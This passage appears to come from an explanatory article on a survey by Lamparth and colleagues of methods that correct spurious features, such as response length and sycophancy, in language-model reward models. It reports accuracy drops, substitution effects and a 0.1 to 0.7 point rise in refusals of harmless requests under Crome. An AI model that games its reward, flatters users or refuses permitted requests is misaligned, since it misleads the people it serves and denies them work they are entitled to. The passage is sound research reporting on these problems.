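In five of the works, the true reward, or a substitute for it, fell in at least one setting. In one of them, Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the resulting policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with the ordinary policy. The five also include the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, which had losses with some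 reward models in the best-of-64 retest.

Another twelve works trained or selected policies with the corrected reward and reported an improvement, but did not measure enough other characteristics to rule out substitution. They include ODIN, RRM, Crome, bias fitting and the response-conditioned method of Cai and colleagues. Crome comes closest, reporting both length and refusals. Its policies refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected with an ordinary reward model. The remaining thirteen works, including CARD, did not measure the correction's own effect on a policy's true reward. No work in the survey measured the optimised policy's confidence.

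This finding shows that evidence is missing, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The twelve improvements may well be real, and some may have no side effects. The standard is also demanding, since it requires the true reward and a complete list of spurious characteristics. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a study that met this standard could only rule out substitution among the characteristics it measured.

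In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Lamparth and colleagues reported that the link between length and sycophancy changed direction when human and model judges disagreed. The revised version replaces this finding with the two measurements of flattery and length described earlier. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the paper or independently replicated the training experiment.
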